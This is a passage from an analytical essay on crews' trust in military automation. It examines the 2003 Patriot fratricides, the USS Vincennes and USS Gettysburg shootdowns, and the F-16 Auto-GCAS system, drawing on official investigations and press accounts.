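By then some crews had good reason to doubt their screens. Riggs saw false missile tracks appear repeatedly at the battalion's sites in Kuwait before the invasion. Once, an employee of Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, burst into the operations centre shouting "Don't shoot!", and soldiers later said they had nearly shot down a Navy F-18. The battalion commander demanded an explanation from the company. A battery in Jordan had already had similar trouble, but an internal Army report found that nobody had told the units supporting the Marines in Kuwait.

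Just after midnight on 2 April, Lieutenant Nathan White was flying one of two Navy F/A-18s back to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk. The jets were near Karbala, where intelligence officers had predicted heavy attacks with chemical warheads, and the Patriot crews below were on high alert.

The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports CENTCOM's summary of what followed. One battery mistook White's aircraft for an Iraqi missile and told the battalion's command post, which also designated it a missile. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for the battery. Each report made the other crews more confident that it was a missile. The command post then ordered the launch of two missiles.

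Hawley gives a different account of the order and the track. He writes that the battalion's tactical director told the batteries to "bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, the order caused the first available launcher to fire. The director either did not know this would happen or forgot under pressure. In Hawley's account, radar interference had created a false track. The interceptor's own seeker searched for a ballistic missile near the predicted point and found White's aircraft instead.

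Riggs's unnamed sources agree with Hawley about the order but with CENTCOM about the track, which they say was the F/A-18 itself appearing as a missile. They also say that the symbol looked unlike any false track the crew had seen, and that the interceptors launched before anyone could check the target's speed. None of the battalion's data recorders was working, so investigators could not use recordings to settle these points.

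The disagreement affects what the case shows about trust. If the command post ordered a launch because several screens showed the same classification, its staff relied on the machine's judgment. They may also have counted one error several times, since batteries that share software and are exposed to the same interference don't provide independent evidence. If the director meant only to prepare, he had not yet decided to rely on the classification. His mistake was about the mode, and someone who distrusted the classification could have made it too.

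The actions of other crews suggest how important time was. Riggs's sources told him that a battery about 100 miles to the south saw White's wingman displayed as a ballistic missile and received orders to launch. It was further from the apparent threat, so its officers had time to examine the flight data, and they held fire. The next day, the battery that had shot White down saw 15 ballistic missiles on its screens at once and had lost contact with its command post. It had authority to fire, but its officers no longer trusted the system and did nothing. The sources believed that the tracks were friendly aircraft. The officers were right to distrust the system that day, but people could have died if one of the 15 had been a real missile.

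After White's death, commanders barred crews from using fully automatic operation. The Air Force also required batteries to get its controllers' approval for each shot, even in self-defence. Hawley considers this requirement unworkable against ballistic missiles, which often leave too little time for approval, and writes that it effectively took Patriot out of the war. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles, so crews never had to defend against one under the restriction.

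### The pilots' fear

The pilots flew over these batteries without knowing how the computers had labelled their aircraft. Many allied pilots considered Patriot a greater threat than any surface-to-air missile Iraq had, according to *The Unseen War*, Benjamin Lambeth's history of the air campaign, which David Axe quotes in The National Interest's *Fact* (2021). "The Patriots scared the Hell out of us," one F-16 pilot said. Aircrews' stress rose noticeably when they flew within a battery's range. When a Patriot radar locked on to them, more than a few dropped chaff to confuse it, manoeuvred hard, and called radar control aircraft to get the battery to break its lock.

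This evidence is retrospective, and nobody measured the pilots' fear. But it includes behaviour as well as words, and the behaviour is consistent with a fear of being shot down. Shortly before his death, White emailed his mother about "steering clear of the Patriot batteries". His father said the only warning White and his fellow pilots had received was news of the Tornado.

On 24 March, the day after the Tornado was lost, a Patriot radar locked on to an Air Force F-16 about 30 miles south of Najaf. The pilot fired an anti-radiation missile, which damaged the radar but hurt no one. The day before, a Patriot crew had wrongly believed that one of these missiles was coming towards them.

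Fear of Patriot in particular was probably not why the F-16 pilot fired. The Air Force said he hadn't known the radar was American. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, told the Los Angeles Times (*Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*) that the pilot may have mistaken it for an Iraqi missile site. Another F-16 pilot said pilots now had one fewer radar that could target them. His remark shows resentment among pilots, but it isn't reliable evidence of what the pilot who fired knew.

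### What two in eleven leaves out

Hawley counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against ballistic missiles and two that were fratricides. That is a fratricide rate of 18%, which the commanding general of the Army's air defence centre found unacceptable. The rate is useful for measuring how often a decision to fire was wrong, but it is badly misleading as a measure of the danger to a pilot, because it includes only the occasions when a battery fired.

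Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties and Patriots shot down two aircraft, or roughly one for every 20,500 sorties. If every sortie had carried the same risk, a pilot who flew 30 of them would have had about a one in 700 chance of being shot down by a Patriot. The real risk must have varied a great deal, since some routes were far from the batteries and others passed directly over them. The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Department of Defense, estimated that Patriots may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If there were two million observations, the two fatal errors would amount to a rate of one in a million.

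The 18% also depends on how many missiles Iraq fired. If batteries had engaged another 90 ballistic missiles without shooting down any more aircraft, the figure would have fallen to 2%, but each flight would have been just as dangerous. The earlier base-rate calculation has the same problem.

The ratio also doesn't measure what the launches achieved. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and found that none of the missiles caused damage or deaths among coalition forces. Batteries ignored another six Iraqi missiles because of where they were going to land, according to Arms Control Today's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited*. Critics had reason to be sceptical of early claims, because after the 1991 war the Army cut its count of destroyed warheads from 45 to 24, and a congressional study found good evidence for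 between none and four. But the Board made its assessment more than a year after the 2003 war, and based the eight successes on observations by several other sensors.

The pilots' fear was therefore reasonable, as long as it was in proportion to the small danger on each flight. After the Tornado was lost, they knew that a battery could shoot down an aircraft on a normal return route. Their comparison with Iraqi weapons may also have been sound. In April 2003 the Los Angeles Times described the Tornado and the F/A-18 as the only planes confirmed shot down in the war, although investigations were still under way.

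Pilots who feared the Patriots could do little to protect themselves. The Tornado's crew had made the right checks and returned at the published speed and height. There was a procedure for aircraft with failed IFF, but they didn't know theirs had failed. White died even though he knew about the danger. Attacking a Patriot radar might have made pilots slightly safer, but it would have endangered the radar's crew and left troops without protection from Iraqi missiles.

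### An organisation that taught trust

The Defense Science Board's review, which ran from August 2003 to June 2004, identified three main shortfalls. First, Mode 4 IFF had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises, and the Board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. Second, the air-defence systems shared too little information, which could leave a battery "very much alone". Third, Patriot's operation was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

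That approach suited a heavy missile attack, in which a crew that stopped to check every track would be too slow. But in Iraq, friendly sorties outnumbered enemy ballistic missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The Board called for operators to be more involved and have more control, with changes to software, displays and training. It also called for safe corridors for returning aircraft.

The British inquiry had similarly found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and that their training had concentrated on recognising generic threats rather than identifying false alarms. So even fully qualified crews had little practice at deciding that the computer was wrong.

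### The Army Research Laboratory's review

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre at Fort Bliss in Texas, asked the Army Research Laboratory for help. He described an operator's work as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic", and asked how a crew could be vigilant at the right time. He also worried about what he called "absolute trust in automation".

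Hawley led the review. In the summer and autumn of 2004, his team read the inquiry documents, interviewed knowledgeable people around Fort Bliss, and watched Patriot training and operations. Vane wanted to know how air defence had reached a point where the two incidents were almost inevitable, not to have them reconstructed again, so the team traced the causes back through design, training and staffing.

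The chain of causes began when Patriot's designers automated many functions and left the operators whatever the computer couldn't handle, without establishing whether people could do that work. Parasuraman and Riley called this practice the abuse of automation. Operational tests then showed that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks. Engineers did not fully correct the problem, and warnings about it did not reach crews' training or procedures. Meanwhile, Patriot's apparent success in 1991 encouraged what Hawley calls a norm of "unwarranted trust in automation".

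Training and staffing made this worse. The Army board of inquiry criticised Patriot training for "rote drills" that left little room for judgement. Crews who performed the drills well believed they were ready for combat, but events in combat did not follow the drills. The Army also tended to put inexperienced people in key positions in the control stations and battalion command posts. Hawley concluded that these conditions had made operators likely to accept the system's recommendations without enough thought, but that most of the responsibility lay with other people, who had made the relevant decisions years earlier.

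The review gives a plausible history of the organisation, but it did not measure any crew's trust or compare crews with more and less training. Vane had named excessive trust as a problem before the review began. Hawley had warned against automatic mode in an unpublished 1992 paper, so he started with a clear view of the likely causes. The Defense Science Board's similar conclusion makes the diagnosis more credible, although both groups drew on some of the same inquiries.

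Thin expertise explains the incidents better than poor vigilance or "absolute trust" does, particularly in Hawley's account of 2 April, where a tactical director gave an order without realising that it would make a battery fire. Vigilance usually means noticing a rare event, and the crews in both incidents noticed their tracks at once but had more trouble interpreting them. "Absolute trust" is too strong for the battalion in Kuwait, whose soldiers and commander had openly questioned the false tracks.

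### Training proposals and what the Army adopted

The Laboratory's remedy was to give operators a more meaningful role in each engagement and train them well enough to perform it. *Training for Effective Human Supervisory Control of Air and Missile Defense Systems* (Hawley, Mares and Giammanco, 2006) contains the training proposals.

The training would begin with a new analysis of what operators have to do, since the Army often just updated old task lists. Instructors would then build simulated air battles around the skills in that analysis. For example, to teach operators to recognise a false track, they would write several scenarios in which tracks were false for different reasons, and define in advance what a good response would be. An expert would watch the trainees, explain why each decision was good or bad, and let them try again. Trainees would finish when they reached the required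 standard, however long that took. The standard would apply to the whole air battle, because a trainee could pass every separate task and still be "clueless" about the battle itself.

Operators would first master normal operations and then train for situations that break the routine. The report supports the Defense Science Board's call for "unbriefed surprises", but warns against simply repeating the events of 2003, since the next failures may look different. It recommends that crews understand the system well enough to notice when its label for a target makes no sense. Crews also have to avoid distrusting the system altogether, and the report describes a "fine line between blind faith and wholesale mistrust".

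The report cites one estimate that a novice needs at least 5,000 hours of practice, or about two years of full-time work, to become an entry-level expert in a complex activity. Another estimate puts it at 10,000 hours. These figures come from general research on expertise, so they don't establish how long a Patriot operator needs. But they help explain why the report describes the Army's practice of moving people quickly between jobs as a serious obstacle to building expertise.

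The Army adopted some of this. It developed new software and tested a larger fire coordination centre at battalion level, which could take over firing decisions from the two-person crew in the van. When Hawley's team observed preparations for the test in 2005 and 2006, the unit completed its training events but missed its performance goals. Simulated fratricides, and the conditions that lead to them, were still "all-too-frequent" during the test. The Army's evaluators concluded that operators needed more preparation for the new software than the existing training standard provided.

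Hawley reported in 2017 that the Army had accepted that Patriot is sometimes wrong. It had added oversight to firing decisions, put incidents like those of 2003 into training, and taught operators to question the system's classifications. But courses were not much longer, and operators still left the job before they became proficient. Errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests of new software, especially when events departed from the script. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a poorly trained crew is in effect fully automatic.

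### Was the software to blame?

Some critics blamed the people who developed and bought Patriot rather than its operators. They pointed first to its false tracks. John Pike, a defence analyst, compared the system to a haunted house, because every radar could report a separate track for the same object and confuse the computer. Theodore Postol, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told Riggs that the Army's Patriot organisation had "a long history of failing to fix problems". Raytheon's trainer in Kuwait couldn't reproduce the false tracks for practice, so preparing crews for them would have been hard even with a good training programme.

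Joseph Cirincione, who had led the congressional study after the 1991 war, argued that the Army had never fully tested its improvements. The Los Angeles Times reported that in four operational tests of the newest interceptor, the PAC-3, only two of seven missiles destroyed their targets. Those tests measured whether interceptors hit what the system aimed at, so they are weak evidence about misclassification. The Tornado inquiry is better evidence because it found that the classification criteria were too broad. Tighter criteria might have prevented the launch even if the crew had trusted the system just as much.

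Hawley accepts much of this criticism. He describes the Pentagon's buying process as an "irreversible waterfall", in which officials fix the requirements at the start and leave most testing until there is little time or money for redesign. According to his 2007 report, developers also knew that Patriot sometimes misclassified tracks and assumed that operators would compensate, but never tested whether they could. That decision connects the two explanations, because it turned an engineering problem into a training problem for crews who had not been adequately warned about it.

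The Army can make Patriot much safer by training operators better if they can catch most errors given time and practice. The decision to spare White's wingman suggests that they sometimes can. But the battery near Karbala had only seconds, a convincing symbol and apparent confirmation from other units. Even an expert crew might have fired in that position, and pilots would be safer in such cases if the computer made fewer mistakes.

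### Kuwait, 2026

In March 2026, three American F-15E fighters were shot down over Kuwait. CENTCOM announced on 2 March that the incident was friendly fire and that the pilots were safe. Suspicion first fell on a Patriot battery, but later press reports attributed the shootdowns to the pilot of a Kuwaiti F/A-18. If those reports are right, a pilot's mistake caused the incident, and it is not further evidence against Patriot's software or the training of its crews.

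## Aegis warship crews under attack, 1988 and 2024

On 3 July 1988, the US Navy cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. On 22 December 2024, the cruiser Gettysburg fired missiles at two American fighters over the Red Sea, destroying one. Both ships used the Aegis combat system, and both had come under attack within the previous few hours. Their crews mistook harmless aircraft for threats, as Patriot crews did in 2003. The data recorders on Vincennes were working, unlike the Patriot battalion's, so investigators could compare the computer's data with what the crew reported.

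### What Aegis does and what it leaves to the crew

Aegis connects a warship's radar, computers, displays and missile launchers. Its SPY-1 radar tracks many aircraft and missiles at once. The computer gives each one a track number, combines the radar data with identification friend or foe (IFF) replies and reports from other ships, and shares the result over a data link. Even in 1988, the system could run with high automation, from tracking a target to firing at it, according to *Machine Failing*, an article on how software contributes to military accidents.

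The crew works in the combat information centre, a dark room full of consoles. The Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes the one on Vincennes. Commanders watched four large screens, each about a metre square, where symbols showed each track's position and heading. Operators also had a small text display, the character read-out, which gave details of the track they had selected, including its altitude. The large screens couldn't show altitude in real time.

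Aegis did not identify types of aircraft, and the radar operators couldn't tell a large aircraft from a small one. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, stressed the first point when he endorsed the report. The crew had to work out what a track was from its altitude, speed, route, IFF replies and radio answers. Aegis was operating semi-automatically, and the missiles could not launch until the captain turned a key, so the ship would not have fired if he had frozen.

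### Seven minutes on USS Vincennes

Vincennes had never been in combat before that morning. The Navy had sent the ship to the Persian Gulf at short notice, and the crew had missed two of the usual preparatory exercises. Intelligence reports warned of an Iranian attack around the 4 July holiday. Iran had just moved F-14 fighters to Bandar Abbas, a joint military and civilian airport. An Iraqi aircraft had hit the frigate USS Stark by mistake the year before, and since then the rules of engagement had emphasized that captains could fire without waiting to be fired on.

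When the airliner took off, Vincennes and the frigate Elmer Montgomery had been firing at Iranian gunboats for about four minutes. One of the boats had earlier fired towards Vincennes's helicopter. The Navy historian Cox (2018) writes in *The Fog of War* that those shots were probably a warning. According to Cox, Captain Will Rogers pursued the boats into Iranian waters against standing orders, so he had helped to create the real danger his ship faced. Cox adds that the Navy at first kept the move into Iranian waters out of the public report.

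Iran Air 655, an Airbus bound for Dubai, left Bandar Abbas 27 minutes late. Vincennes's radar detected it 47 nautical miles away, and an operator labelled it as unknown and assumed to be hostile. A sailor checked the airline timetable and found no match. Cox attributes this to the delay, the darkness of the room and a difference in time zones.

The next mistake involved IFF. The airliner was transmitting a Mode III code, which both civilian and military aircraft use. But the identification supervisor's IFF box briefly showed a Mode II code, which only military aircraft use and which the Navy associated with Iranian F-14s. The box accepted replies from a set distance, which the operator had to change by hand as a target moved. The supervisor had left the distance set to the airport for almost 90 seconds, so the box was probably picking up a military aircraft on the ground there. Atmospheric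 conditions that day could have carried its signal unusually far. The main Aegis computer never attached the Mode II code to the airliner.

The supervisor announced a possible F-14, and another operator put that label on the large screen. One officer jumped up and said the aircraft might be commercial, and Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him. Around the same time, the forward gun jammed. The ship turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other gun, and books and loose equipment fell off the consoles.

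The crew repeatedly radioed warnings but got no answer. The pilot was busy talking to air traffic control and probably wasn't listening to the emergency frequency. Rogers told his admiral that he would fire at 20 nautical miles unless the aircraft turned away. When it reached that distance he waited, because the ship had detected none of a fighter's electronic emissions. In the last minute he heard that the aircraft was descending and speeding up, and he fired when it was about ten miles away. The aircraft was at 13,500 feet when the missiles hit, still climbing and inside its airway.

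The Department of Defense report sets the recorded altitudes beside what members of the crew remembered:

| Distance from ship (nautical miles) | Altitude in the Aegis data (feet) | Altitudes that crew members recalled (feet) |
|---:|---:|---|
| about 30 | 7,000 | 8,000 to 9,000 |
| 22 | 9,200 | 10,300 |
| 15 | 11,000 | 11,000; 7,700 |
| 10 | 12,950 | 10,000 and falling; 7,800 |

### The inquiry's explanation: stress and expectation

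Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist why the crew's memories differed from the tapes. He concluded from their advice that stress, fixation on a task and unconscious distortion of data "may have played a major role". The advisers suggested "scenario fulfillment", in which a person who is sure what is happening unconsciously makes new information fit that belief.

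Their main example was the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer who reported track data over an internal voice circuit. After the F-14 report, he was certain that a fighter was attacking, and he reported that the aircraft's altitude was falling when his read-out should have shown it rising. He thought the officer in charge of his team was inexperienced, began to act as a leader himself, and was shouting by the end.

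An air-warfare officer beside Rogers passed these reports on. The correct altitude was on the console in front of him, but he didn't look, because he had worked with the men who gave the reports and had "no reason to doubt them". Rogers in turn relied on the officer. Fogarty thought that Rogers might not have fired if he had used only the computer's information. The decision is a poor example of automation bias because Rogers ultimately relied on a chain of people.

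The crew had some grounds for expecting an attack. Iranian fighters had taken off during a battle with the US Navy on 18 April. In the month before the shootdown, American ships made 150 radio challenges to aircraft, 125 of them to Iranian military aircraft and two to airliners. But those figures cover only aircraft that a ship challenged. The report lists ten civilian flights scheduled to leave Bandar Abbas that day, some of them legs of the same journey, and eight entries for F-14 patrols from there in the whole previous week. On those figures alone, an aircraft leaving that airport was much more likely to be an airliner than a fighter. The gunfight made a fighter more likely, but nobody on board had time to work out by how much.

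The expectation also made it hard for contrary evidence to count, so the aircraft was in effect a threat until proved otherwise. Crowe argued that an attacker might disguise himself by transmitting a civilian code or flying along an airway. Both points are reasonable, but together they left an airliner with few ways to show it was harmless except answering the radio or turning away. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Pentagon Admits Error in Downing Iranian Jet, Clears Captain, Crew*, Crowe told reporters that Rogers had never received the clear evidence he thought he needed that the aircraft had not come to join the fight.

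A steady climb was one of the better remaining signs that the aircraft was harmless. Crowe doubted that the false reports of a descent had been decisive, since an aircraft at 13,000 feet could still attack. General George Crist, who commanded US forces in the region, thought the reports "may have been pivotal". Rogers had been ready to fire at 20 miles, before those reports reached him, which supports Crowe's view. But Rogers had also chosen to wait, so a correct report of a climb might have made him wait longer.

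Some of the evidence for distorted perception may instead be evidence of distorted memory. Several men remembered an altitude of 7,800 feet, and one testified that he couldn't get the number out of his mind. The tapes show that the aircraft was at that height 33 seconds after the missile struck, while it was falling into the sea. Fogarty also allowed that the coordinator might have read out the shrinking distance and the listeners mistaken it for altitude. Expecting an attack would make either error harder to notice, but both could have happened without anyone seeing a false number on a screen.

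### The case against the display

*Machine Failing* puts more weight on how the Navy and its contractor, RCA, designed Aegis. In the mid-1970s Matt Jaffe, an RCA engineer who had served on ships with earlier versions of such systems, argued for an indicator of whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. RCA left it out, so an operator had to read the altitude at two different times and compare the numbers in his head or on paper.

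Jaffe recalled that the Navy reviewed the written requirements in a single meeting of a few hours. Hawley criticised the same one-way development process in Patriot. Tests then did little to expose the problem. Government auditors found that crews could guess the direction, timing and type of the simulated attacks, partly because other aircraft left the area just before a test began. The auditors did their interviews before the shootdown, so hindsight can't explain their criticism. The tests were poor evidence of how a crew would cope with an ambiguous track in a crowded sky.

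A separate argument is that a reassigned track number led the crew to confuse the airliner with another aircraft. Vincennes first shared the airliner with other ships as track 4474. The frigate USS Sides had numbered it 4131, and the system adopted that number. The system then gave 4474 to a US Navy jet descending to land on a carrier in the Gulf of Oman. In Cox's account, Rogers asked about 4474 and heard that it was descending at 450 knots, which was true of the jet. The system did not alert operators that the number had changed.

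Fogarty's report rejects a mix-up in the data link because no two aircraft had the track number 4131 at once. That does not rule out a mix-up over 4474, which two aircraft had one after the other. The report's timeline shows that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds shortly before the launch, when it belonged to an aircraft 110 miles away flying at 448 knots. Men on Vincennes later remembered the supposed F-14 flying at 445 or 450 knots, although the airliner's recorded speed before it was hit was never much above 385. The similar speeds hint at a mix-up, but the operator who called up the track was not the coordinator who reported the descent, and the coordinator remembered that the number had changed.

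The official report praised Aegis, but in it Fogarty recommended that the Navy consider showing altitude on the large screens and making the IFF box follow a selected target automatically. Crowe wanted the screens to show "ascending" or "descending", which is close to what Jaffe had asked for more than a decade earlier. Another display fault had made the airliner look suspicious. The large screen drew the airliner's 20-mile-wide airway as a single line, and Rogers thought it odd that the aircraft was three or four miles from the centre.

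Better displays would probably have helped, because the crew had the right numbers but didn't connect them. In successive radio warnings, Vincennes's operators gave the aircraft's altitude as 4,000, 7,000, 9,000 and 10,000 feet. An upward arrow on the display would have made the climb obvious to everyone in the room. Even without one, the air-warfare officer could have checked the report of a steep dive by glancing at the existing read-out, which showed an altitude above 11,000 feet. He had 20 to 30 seconds to look, during a gunfight, and the design of his job made this harder because he was also the ship's main radio talker.

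Trust in Aegis may also have kept people outside Vincennes from voicing useful doubts. According to Cox, David Carlson, the captain of Sides, judged the aircraft to be an airliner but said nothing because he assumed that Vincennes, which had a more capable radar, could see more than he could. According to the Department of Defense report, however, Carlson considered the aircraft no threat partly because F-14s were poor at attacking ships, so he may not have ruled out a fighter. Two of his crew thought it was a pilgrimage flight, but the officer they said they had told did not remember hearing it. The admiral who approved the engagement could not check the track himself and also relied on his confidence in Rogers and in Aegis, although the crew of Vincennes, not Aegis, had identified the aircraft as an F-14.

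### USS Gettysburg in the Red Sea

By December 2024, Yemen's Houthi forces had tried to attack US Navy forces more than 200 times in about 14 months. The cruiser Gettysburg was in charge of air defence for the group of ships around the carrier Harry S. Truman. When it shot down a Navy F/A-18, it had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the group and had rejoined it three days earlier, according to TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*. The Navy released a redacted version of its 152-page investigation in December 2025.

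On the evening of 21 December, the group launched its first strikes on Houthi positions, which Gettysburg's crew had not helped plan. Link 16, the data link through which ships and aircraft share their positions, went down for about three hours. The Houthis responded sooner than the crew expected, and commanders reassigned some of the strike aircraft to air defence. Air Force Times reports that the change surprised Gettysburg's captain, Justin Hodges, who called his superiors to object. Fabey reports in *Investigations highlight mishaps of USS Harry S Truman deployment in Red Sea* that the group then spent several hours defending itself against cruise missiles and drones.

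Gettysburg's IFF had been failing on and off for weeks. Sometimes the display showed old data, and sometimes it failed to match a reply to the right track. The crew did not properly report these faults up the chain of command. While the fighters were flying back to the carrier, a new shift that did not know IFF was malfunctioning took over in the combat information centre, according to The Washington Times (2025). The ship had also reduced its radar coverage so that its helicopter could land, and the radar aircraft overhead was also having problems.

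Watchstanders, the sailors on duty at the consoles, believed that all friendly aircraft had landed. If so, two objects approaching the carrier at night, after hours of missile attacks, would very likely have been hostile. The objects were fighters, which the crew labelled unknown and then mistook for anti-ship cruise missiles. The ship fired at both within about a minute and targeted a third without firing. Investigators attributed the error to distraction and to an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working.

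The strike group's legal officer was the first to notice friendly symbols where the crew had reported a missile. Then a voice came over the radio: "Stop shooting at us." Air Force Times reports that the battle watch captain did not order the ship to hold fire or break off for almost five minutes. TWZ describes calls to cease fire that people ignored or did not hear. Both accounts could be true if someone other than the watch captain made the calls. The delay did not cause the loss of the first jet, because the ship had fired both missiles in the first minute or so, but it left any other aircraft in the area exposed to the same mistake.

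### What the aircrews saw

The two men in the first fighter, which was carrying fuel for other aircraft, were approaching Truman when they saw the missile leave Gettysburg. They assumed it was meant for a Houthi drone, but it turned towards them at the top of its climb. The pilot asked his weapons officer if he was seeing it, and the officer said he was watching it. The pilot later told investigators that his life flashed before his eyes and he judged that they had no options. They ejected, and the pilot heard a loud pop as he hung from his parachute. Rescuers pulled both men out of the sea.

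The second crew watched that explosion and then saw another missile turn towards them. The pilot lit the afterburners and thought they should eject, but he asked for "one more second" with his hand on the ejection handle. They saw the missile's motor burn out. The missile passed one or two plane-lengths behind them, close enough to shake the aircraft, and exploded in the water. They landed safely.

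These are among the clearest accounts of fear in this history, and the crews' fear matched the danger from the moment each missile turned. Before that, the first crew had an innocent explanation for the launch because they trusted their own ship. The two crews made opposite choices, and everyone survived. The second crew's decision worked because the missile ran out of power in time, which the first crew had no reason to count on.

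Some details come from an account that the first pilot shared with squadron mates and that a third party later posted online. Investigators found that the aircrew were upset because nobody seemed to be preventing a repeat or holding anyone responsible. A pilot can have good reason to distrust a ship he has to fly past the next night, even after he recovers from the brief terror.

### Correct data misread, faulty data believed

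Overtrust in machines describes the Gettysburg case better than the Vincennes case. On Gettysburg the equipment was failing, and the watchstanders, unaware of this, trusted IFF more than its condition warranted. On Vincennes the radar data was correct, but the crew's reports did not match it, and the officers trusted one another's reports too much.

A hidden IFF fault is dangerous because the crew can mistake a missing reply for evidence that an aircraft is hostile. In the earlier example of an invented air-defence battery, a missing IFF reply raised the probability that an alert was correct from about 50% to 95%. If the ship's own equipment has failed, it receives no replies from friendly aircraft either, so the probability stays at about 50%, but a crew that doesn't know about the fault will act as though it were 95%.

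The contrast has limits. Vincennes's error began with an IFF box that was easy to misuse, and Gettysburg's crew still had "multiple data points" that should have identified the jets as friendly. Both crews also interpreted ambiguous evidence according to what they believed was happening. Vincennes's crew believed that a fighter was coming to help the gunboats, and Gettysburg's crew believed that no friendly aircraft were left in the air.

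The two crews also failed to correct mistakes in different ways. U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025) lists a lack of "forceful backup" among the causes of the Gettysburg incident, meaning that crew members did not challenge a mistake firmly enough. On Vincennes, the officer who suggested that the aircraft was an airliner spoke up once, while the mistaken coordinator repeated himself and shouted. Training people to be forceful helps only if they also check that they are right.

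The two investigations judged the captains by different standards. Fogarty found that Rogers had acted prudently, given what his crew told him and the short time he had. The Gettysburg investigators judged Hodges's decision against all the information available to him and called it "neither responsible nor prudent". Rogers would have done worse under that stricter standard, because his ship's computer had the aircraft's correct altitude throughout.

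### Fear, workload and expectation

The evidence from Vincennes points to high arousal in the crew, but less clearly to fear. The medical advisers arrived after the hearings had closed, and no one had measured the crew's heart rates or asked them about their feelings at the time. The coordinator said he kept repeating his reports so that officers busy with the gunboats would not forget the aircraft. That could reflect fear of the aircraft, but also frustration with a crowded voice circuit. A camera team on board filmed cheering and shouting that Cox compares to a football game. Rogers also let the aircraft come ten miles closer than he had planned, which does not suggest panic.

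Workload explains much of what went wrong, even without fear. Rogers had three minutes and 40 seconds between learning of the possible threat and deciding to fire, and he spent much of that time on the gunboats and the jammed gun. The crew's expectation of an attack explains why a brief Mode II signal persuaded them when an officer's suggestion that the plane was an airliner did not. Fear could have strengthened both effects by narrowing people's attention or making an attack seem more likely. But a calm, overloaded crew with the same beliefs might have made the same mistakes.

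The public accounts of Gettysburg contain even less about how the ship's crew felt. They describe distraction, poor situational awareness and false beliefs after hours of attacks. Crew members who had spent the night under missile fire may well have been frightened, but that is an inference, and only the people in the aircraft are on record as having felt fear. To separate fear from workload, researchers would have to vary them independently. For example, they could give crews the same ambiguous track and the same number of other tasks, with and without a simulated attack. Crist proposed something close to this in 1988, suggesting that the Navy build measures of stress and human performance into its battle simulations.

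### Repairs, training and the captains

After the Gettysburg incident, the Navy found that the IFF software faults affected other types of ship. More than 30 of its surface warships had taken part in the recent fighting, so aircrews had been relying on a safeguard with weaknesses shared across ships. By December 2025 the Navy had spent over $55 million correcting faults in Aegis and had introduced 15 training initiatives, officials told TWZ and other reporters. Those figures measure effort, and a better test would be whether a new shift now learns that an IFF system has failed before it has to decide on a target.

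Hodges left his command in January 2025, after what the Washington Times reports was a standard two-year tour. Station HYPO's blog post *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown* states that he was not fired. Air Force Times writes that the Navy relieved him, a term the Navy uses for routine handovers as well as dismissals. The Navy says it held people accountable but has withheld the names and penalties. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, wrote that he himself had failed to assess the combined risk from faulty equipment and an unpractised strike group.

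In 1988, Crist issued a letter of censure to Rogers's air-warfare officer for not checking the information he passed on. The Secretary of Defense had the letter withdrawn, so the nearest operator was not formally blamed. Rogers received the Legion of Merit at the end of his tour.

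## Fighter pilots and aircraft that take the controls

Many fighter pilots now fly aircraft that can take the controls from them. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS) takes over when an aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls it up and returns control to the pilot. The US Air Force has used it on F-16 fighters since 2014, and researchers began studying pilots' trust in it before it entered service.

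Auto GCAS is meant to prevent controlled flight into terrain, in which a pilot flies a working aircraft into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task, or unconscious after a hard turn. *Auto GCAS*, a page by Lockheed Martin, which builds the F-16, attributes 26% of Air Force aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to such crashes.

### How the system takes over

*Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, by Niedober, Ho and colleagues, describes how the system keeps an aircraft from hitting the ground. The navigation system locates the aircraft on a digital map of the terrain. The computer projects the aircraft's path over the map, draws a profile of the ground nearby, and compares the two using a model of how sharply the aircraft could pull up. If a collision is imminent, the computer waits until almost the last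 moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, which makes the pilot feel five times as heavy. It returns control to the pilot as soon as the danger has passed.

The pilot can see a recovery coming. Two arrowheads, called chevrons, appear at the sides of the head-up display, the glass screen in front of the pilot. They move towards each other and meet when the recovery begins. The pilot can override the system or switch it off for a whole flight.

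Like Patriot in automatic mode, Auto-GCAS acts unless a person stops it. But Auto-GCAS is meant to save pilots who freeze or faint, while a Patriot operator who froze could let a missile launch at a friendly aircraft.

Engineers began work on Auto-GCAS in 1984. The first version used a radar altimeter, which measures height above the ground directly below and so gives little warning of a ridge ahead. Later versions added a digital map. The project had a low priority for years, and when the Air Force ran out of money for it in 1996, the team found a partner in Sweden. In 2003, the US Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. A study in 2005 and 2006 found that the rate of controlled flight into terrain had not changed despite the many ground-warning systems on fighters. It also found that the fighter fleet could meet the target only with Auto-GCAS.

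### Why avoiding the ground came third

In order of priority, the designers required the system to do no harm to the pilot or the aircraft, not interfere with the mission, and avoid collisions.

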